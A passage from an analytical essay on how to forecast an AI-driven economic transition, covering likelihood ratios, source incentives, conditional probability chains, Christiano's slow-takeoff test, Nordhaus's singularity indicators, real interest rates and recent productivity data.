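| Someone in the AI industry predicts it | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 5% | 0.4% |
| AI research speeds up more than experts expected | 60% | 20% | 3 | 11% | 0.9% |
| By 2031, world output rises 6% above its previous peak within a year | 50% | 2% | 25 | 51% | 7% |

In 2022 the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian wrote that US growth could rise from 2 or 3% to more than 20% in ten years. Predictions of this kind are the weakest evidence, because although somebody in the industry would almost certainly make one if a boom were coming, somebody probably would anyway, and a striking prediction spreads further than a dull one. If people announce a new era in eight out of ten decades that don't have one, hearing the announcement can raise the odds of a new era by at most a quarter.

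More specific claims can move a forecast further, because they are rarer. The history that Karnofsky cites found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that. This contradicts the common view that human-level AI has been just around the corner for seventy years. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If experts said human-level AI was near in only two of the six decades before the present boom, hearing it from them now could as much as triple the odds.

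A capability result should move a growth forecast only to the extent that the two sides expected different results. Moll and Imas already expect rapid progress in AI, so another record score should hardly change their view of growth. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic was more informative because it surprised METR's staff.

Measured growth is the strongest evidence in the table because it would be improbable if a sceptical theory were true. The words "above its previous peak" exclude rebounds from recessions, as in the August 2026 bet. Ordinary growth today counts slightly against the claim. If growth would still be ordinary in 2026 in 90% of cases with a transition by 2036 and 99% of cases without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.91, and a probability of 4% falls to 3.7%.

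Multiplying the ratios is valid only when each piece of evidence adds information the others don't. If the insider made the prediction because AI research had sped up, the two rows describe the same fact, and the forecast should stop at 11%.

The last two columns also help explain why people can argue for years without agreeing. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100. The median was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding each other, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and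 their forecasts did not converge.

The essay, written by a sceptic, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people therefore keep the beliefs they started with. This seems largely right. Raising a forecast from 2.5% to 25% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13. An actual jump in output could be evidence that strong, but a growth model provides far weaker evidence when its result depends on assumptions the reader is free to reject.

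### Judging the source

The same prediction can deserve different likelihood ratios depending on who makes it, because some people are more likely than others to make it even if it is false.

People inside AI companies know about models that outsiders haven't seen, so their statements about what AI will soon be able to do deserve extra weight. They don't have the same advantage in knowing how quickly hospitals reorganise or towns approve power lines. As Moll and Imas warn, insiders may also extrapolate from their own workplace.

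A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker's incentives would have led them to make it even if it were false. A company raising money gains from talking about a vast new market, so its optimism is poor evidence even if everyone there is sincere. Statements are better evidence when the speaker risks or loses something by making them, as with a public bet or an AI executive's admission that a product is failing in practice.

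People who agree on a forecast may not have reached it independently. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI would radically increase economic activity, and people still cite him as a key influence on Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. If all three now expect a boom, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the idea separately.

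Sceptics should face the same questions. *Why smart people make weak arguments* discounts AI leaders' promises but adds that incentives mislead critics too, especially writers and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens. An economist whose university takes three years to approve a new course may be extrapolating from the workplace as much as any engineer. An economist who predicts 2% growth every year will nearly always be right, but would have predicted the same just before a transition. The prediction is therefore little evidence that no transition is coming.

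In the best-known survey of economists on growth to 2100, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year, and their answers imply a probability of explosive growth far below 1%. But Davidson notes that they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, and that the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not ask about explosive growth. The survey is therefore good evidence of what economists consider normal growth, but much weaker evidence of how they would judge the argument that growth will depart from it.

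### From a claim to a forecast

The first step is to turn the claim into a level and a date. If US growth had climbed evenly from 2% to Bavarian's 20% over ten years, the economy would have ended 2.8 times as large, and growth would have reached about 8% by the fourth year, 2026. The IMF forecast 2.1% for the advanced economies that year. A late surge could still prove him right because he didn't specify a path, which is a reason to ask for one. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* is a good model of precision. It sets a threshold and a deadline, names the official data series, specifies which estimate decides a result between 14.5% and 15.5%, and rules out reopening the bet when statisticians revise the figures.

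Next, list what must happen and give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. For the bet's threshold of 15% growth in US output per person by the end of 2033, a forecaster might write:

- AI can do most office work as cheaply as people by 2031: 50%
- Given that, firms hand most of it over within two years: 15%
- Given both, people and firms buy the extra output: 60%
- Given all three, no law, shortage or attack keeps growth below 15%: 70%

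The product is about 3%. The common mistake is to use a step's overall probability instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. The overall chance of the second step is only 7.5%, because firms can't hand over work to AI that doesn't exist. That figure already includes the 50% chance of the first step, so multiplying by 50% again counts the same doubt twice and halves the answer.

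Anyone can make an event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. A good check is to add the probabilities of the other ways it could happen. If the forecaster gives a 1% chance that a burst of spending on robots and power stations could produce 15% growth instead, the total rises from 3% to 4%. Someone who believed these numbers would take the sceptics' side of the bet, which breaks even at a probability of about 20%.

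The forecaster should then compare the result with the base rate. If the two are far apart, they should be able to name the evidence that accounts for the gap and state the likelihood ratio needed to justify it. Going from 4% to 50% takes a ratio of 24, so a few impressive demonstrations are not enough.

The final step is to decide in advance what would change the forecast, and in which direction. Suppose, using the percentages in the table, that someone at 4% plans to go to 11% if AI research speeds up unexpectedly. The speed-up has about a 22% chance of happening, so the forecast has to fall to 2% if it doesn't. People often plan only for the rise, so their forecasts drift upwards regardless of what happens.

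## Early signs of a transition

To decide in advance what would change a forecast, a forecaster has to know what the first years of a transition would look like. For most of that time, growth would look ordinary. By the time world output figures showed a clear break, explosive growth might be only a few years away.

### Invisible, then obvious

A sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. A sector that makes up 0.1% of output and doubles in a year therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to growth. If it keeps doubling, it adds a full point a little over three years later. The table assumes that everything else grows by 3% a year.

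| Year | Sector's share of the economy at the start | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 9 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% |

In the first four years, growth never exceeds 3.7%, the world average for 2000 to 2019. World growth was 2.9% in 2019 and 3.5% in 2025, so changes of half a point are routine. Estimates for a year also change while it is still under way. The OECD's latest revision changed its 2026 figure by 0.3 points, more than the sector changes growth in its first two years. Growth is slightly faster in the sixth year than it was in the 1960s, and in the tenth it is explosive.

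The table also assumes that buyers spend more on the sector as its output grows. Computing power multiplied for decades, but its price fell almost as fast, so it remained a small part of total spending. A sector's share of spending is therefore a better early sign than its output.

### Christiano's four-year test

Paul Christiano proposed a test of how much warning people would have before a transition caused by AI. In a "slow takeoff", world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year (AI Impacts, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than any on record. But people would see several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme phase.

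AI Impacts searched the long-run record for periods in which output doubled even though it had never before doubled within a period four times as long. It found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BCE, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled in the six thousand years after 10,000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, probably without having doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. Both cases depend on a few guesses about prehistoric populations.

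There was more warning of the industrial transition than of the farming one. In De Long's series, every doubling since the year 1 has taken at least a third as long as the one before, so the industrial transition would have passed Christiano's test. The farming transition probably would not have.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. Suppose AI can do exactly the same work as people, so that world output is the sum of AI output and human output, and human output grows by 3% a year. The result then depends on how fast AI output grows.

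| AI's output each year grows | World output in the four years before it first doubles in one year |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | rises 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | rises 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | rises 1.3-fold |

Total output has to double in those four years to pass the test, so the test fails if AI's output grows much more than threefold a year. If AI's output grew tenfold a year, total output would grow by an average of only about 6% a year in the four preceding years.

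A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, estimates a 40 to 50% chance that the one-year doubling comes first, up from 30%. Most of that probability is on cases close to the boundary, because AI will need people and equipment, which cannot multiply nearly as fast. However, companies might use a large share of their AI to improve AI. Progress could then speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people rather than billions, and little of that work would appear in world output beforehand.

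### How soon an observer could tell

Acceleration might be visible earlier in AI research than in GDP. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how soon an ideal observer could detect it there. They treat progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average rate of arrival stays constant if progress is steady, and rises by a fixed percentage with each improvement if progress is accelerating.

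The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and the percentage. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, the observer decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time in either case, the observer needs roughly

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the arrival rate. (The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small.) The evidence for acceleration grows in proportion to ℓ²n³, so twice as many improvements provide eight times as much evidence. Most of the evidence therefore arrives late.

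In an example from Li and colleagues, the quality of AI software initially doubles about every 4.5 months, and progress then speeds up enough for the model to reach infinity.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

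Observers can recognise acceleration with more than half of the expected time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but they have hardly any time to react if it consists of a few leaps.

Even an observer who is sure that progress is accelerating cannot predict closely when it will reach infinity. In the model, when each improvement is a doubling, this takes 19 months on average, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. The range narrows only in proportion to the time left. If a precaution takes a year to prepare and must be ready in time with 95% probability, preparation has to begin while AI still takes at least 5.6 months to double. AI already doubles faster than that at the start of this example, so it would be too late to meet the 95% requirement.

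Real observers would do worse, partly because they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that this raises the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If the acceleration may be arbitrarily weak, no test of this kind is reliable, however many improvements it uses. Observers who check repeatedly instead of deciding once will also raise more false alarms. Nobody has a complete list of improvements either, only manuscripts, experiments and model releases of uncertain value.

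Li and colleagues say that their figures are not forecasts, but their calculation shows that detection can be hard even with perfect data. Anyone relying on GDP also has to wait for firms to adopt the new AI and for statisticians to count the results.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, calls a sharp acceleration of growth caused by information technology and AI an economic singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he modeled how this could happen, developed several tests of whether it was near, and looked for signs of it in the national accounts.

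The model depends on how easily information capital, meaning computers and software, can replace other inputs such as labour. When firms pay each input what it adds to output,

capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as machines improve, and growth speeds up.

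An example quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* assumes that σ is 1.25, which makes the exponent only 0.2, and that technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. If capital starts with 40% of income, its share rises to 52% after 25 years and 80% after 94. Extra investment would shorten these times, but a change that eventually transforms the economy could still look like a slow drift for decades.

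Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching singularity:

- capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1)
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the stock of capital is rising relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital
- the national accounts miss a growing amount of productivity growth

Overcoming Bias reports that in four of the six tests in the earlier version of Nordhaus's paper, the best estimates had the wrong sign for an approaching singularity. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth was slowing and capital was shrinking relative to output. The shares of capital and information technology were rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century or more to become dominant. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus again concluded that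 the singularity was not near.

These results were good evidence that no transition had begun, but weaker evidence about the following decades, because the dates a century away depend on the shares continuing to rise at their old pace. That pace would change if machines became able to do much more of people's work.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because a transition could lower that ratio instead of raising it, if machines quickly produce enough to cover their own cost. The falling ratio that Nordhaus counted as evidence against a singularity is therefore ambiguous.

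The lab compares each indicator with a range simulated from data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. An indicator in the top fifth of the range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
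| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of its twelve indicators received a mild or strong rating, when chance alone should produce about two or three. But an indicator that has drifted upwards for decades can score highly without any recent change, because the lab centres each range on the indicator's trend value in 2010. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. Its choice to count persistence as evidence is defensible, but these ratings do not show that AI has changed anything.

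The supply-chain measure is the most direct test of whether machines can replace labour. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, at every stage of production back to the raw materials. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without any paid labour. The actual share is flat or falling slightly.

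American workers' share of income doesn't yet show an effect of AI either. Haver Analytics examines labour's share of private business income up to the first quarter of 2026 and concludes that the widely expected fall caused by AI "hasn't happened yet". Its measure excludes taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. Including them would make labour's share look lower than it is, because customs duties have surged recently.

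### What interest rates can reveal

The indicators in the national accounts change only after the economy does. Interest rates could move earlier because they depend partly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The standard formula is

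r = ρ + θ · g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's preference for having things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. If expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the real rate rises from 3% to 11%. If θ is 2, it rises from 5% to 21%.

Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises interest rates, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point. High rates could therefore reflect either an expectation of rapid growth or a fear of extinction, but low rates would be evidence against both.

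When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 30-year US real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. It also cites a one-year rate of 1.2% as evidence against AGI within twenty years. That argument is much weaker, because the one-year rate depends mainly on what people expect over the next year.

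In its ratings for July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence. The rate is in the top fifth of its usual range but not in the top twentieth. Heavier government borrowing could also have raised it to this level, as could borrowing to pay for data centres, even if they never produce a boom.

Long-term rates also respond less to the possibility of a boom than the simple formula suggests. Suppose consumption per person grows by 2% a year for ten years, then by either 10% or 2% a year for the next twenty. Averaging the value of a 30-year bond over the two outcomes gives the following increases in its real yield.

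| Probability of the boom | Rise in yield if θ = 1 | Rise in yield if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Real yields rise only slightly at first as investors come to see a boom as more likely, because the bond is most valuable if the boom never comes and its owner is poorer than they would have been. Buyers who give a boom a 20% chance will still pay a high price for it. A real yield of 1.6% is strong evidence that investors were not nearly certain of a boom, but they may have given one a 10 or 20% chance. An increase of half a point could easily have other causes.

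The formula also treats everyone as one average person. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, people differ, and AI can reduce interest rates while speeding up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his main result, in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This could happen if people who expect machines to take their jobs save more and prefer safe assets.

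In an earlier model by the same economist (Maresca, 2025), expectations of AI instead push interest rates up long before any breakthrough. Households try to build up wealth before AI arrives because wealth will then be especially valuable, and interest rates diverge from the returns capital earns in production. Since the two models differ on whether rates should rise or fall, a forecaster has to know who expects to gain from AI and who fears losing before drawing conclusions from bond prices.

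Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, which matters because the formula is about consumption. If output rises by 10% but the whole increase goes into data centres, households are no richer that year and have no new reason to stop saving.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American output per hour grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% annual average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the country is moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. His argument relies on a large downward revision to the employment data, because if fewer people produced the same output, each produced more on average. Statisticians cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with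 nearly 1.5 million in 2024, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace.

The revision removed about 400,000 jobs, or a quarter of a per cent of the American workforce. If output and hours per worker were unchanged, that alone would add about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Those who argued for a surge also cited fourth-quarter growth of 3.7%, a running estimate made before the official figure came out.

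CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes the optimistic interpretation of recent productivity figures, and argues that they resemble those of 2009 more than those of the 1990s. In the second half of the 1990s, productivity rose as output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity rose because employers cut jobs and hours faster than output fell.

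This is a good reason not to treat every rise in output per hour as a sign of a boom. AI may still have had an effect, because firms that use it to produce the same output with fewer people would create the same pattern. To find out whether it did, one would need to know whether hiring slowed most where firms used AI most.

A single year is also too little evidence. If annual productivity growth normally has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, a year as good as 2025 would happen by chance about one time in ten. Four such years in a row would be much harder to explain by chance. The Stanford lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, still rated labour productivity growth as neutral in July 2026, meaning it saw no break from recent levels. Even if growth of 2.7% lasted, output per hour would double in 26 years instead of 50, which is far short of a transition.

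AI can raise GDP through investment, as companies buy chips and put up buildings, and through higher productivity. Only the productivity effect depends on what AI can do. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, wrote in February that AI investment was a major source of American growth in 2025, along with extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen. It found the effect on productivity less clear, with tentative signs of a small boost.

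Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose companies in a $30 trillion economy increase their spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year. The extra $300 billion is 1% of GDP, so it adds one percentage point to growth if all the equipment is made at home, or half a point if half of it is imported. If spending then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth in the second year, even though companies are building just as much. If it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts from growth.

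Second, firms and people use AI to produce more. This effect can last after construction stops, and it should appear in industries that buy AI, such as insurance, law and retail, as well as in those that make it.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for distinguishing efficiency gains in producing AI from its wider use. It treats AI as a form of capital made of software, data and computing power, and divides the economy into industries that produce it and industries that use it. Falling prices for AI services show that producers are becoming more efficient, and usually come before wider use. A rising share of income going to AI capital in the industries that use it would indicate that firms there are using it in place of labour.

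So far, much of the measured improvement in productivity is in the industries that produce software. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own related work, in which making and using software accounts for about half of American labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration since 2017. Software-producing industries make up about 6% of the private economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity. The acceleration began several years before chatbots were in common use, so the current kind of AI cannot have started it.

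The accounts may miss some AI use outside the companies that produce it. A law firm that buys computers records an investment, but if it rents AI over the internet, it records an ordinary expense, like electricity. Only the technology company that owns the servers records the capital, so AI use looks more concentrated among AI producers than it is.

Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen, which suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their other estimates are consistent with a slower process, in which firms have not yet made the organisational changes they need and AI mostly improves tasks that were not holding output back.

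Official forecasts show no acceleration. The OECD forecasts world growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. That is consistent with AI changing little, but also with the first three years of a sector that doubles every year. If 2028 were the third of those years, world growth would be about 4.4% in 2030, 5.6% in 2031 and 12% in 2033.
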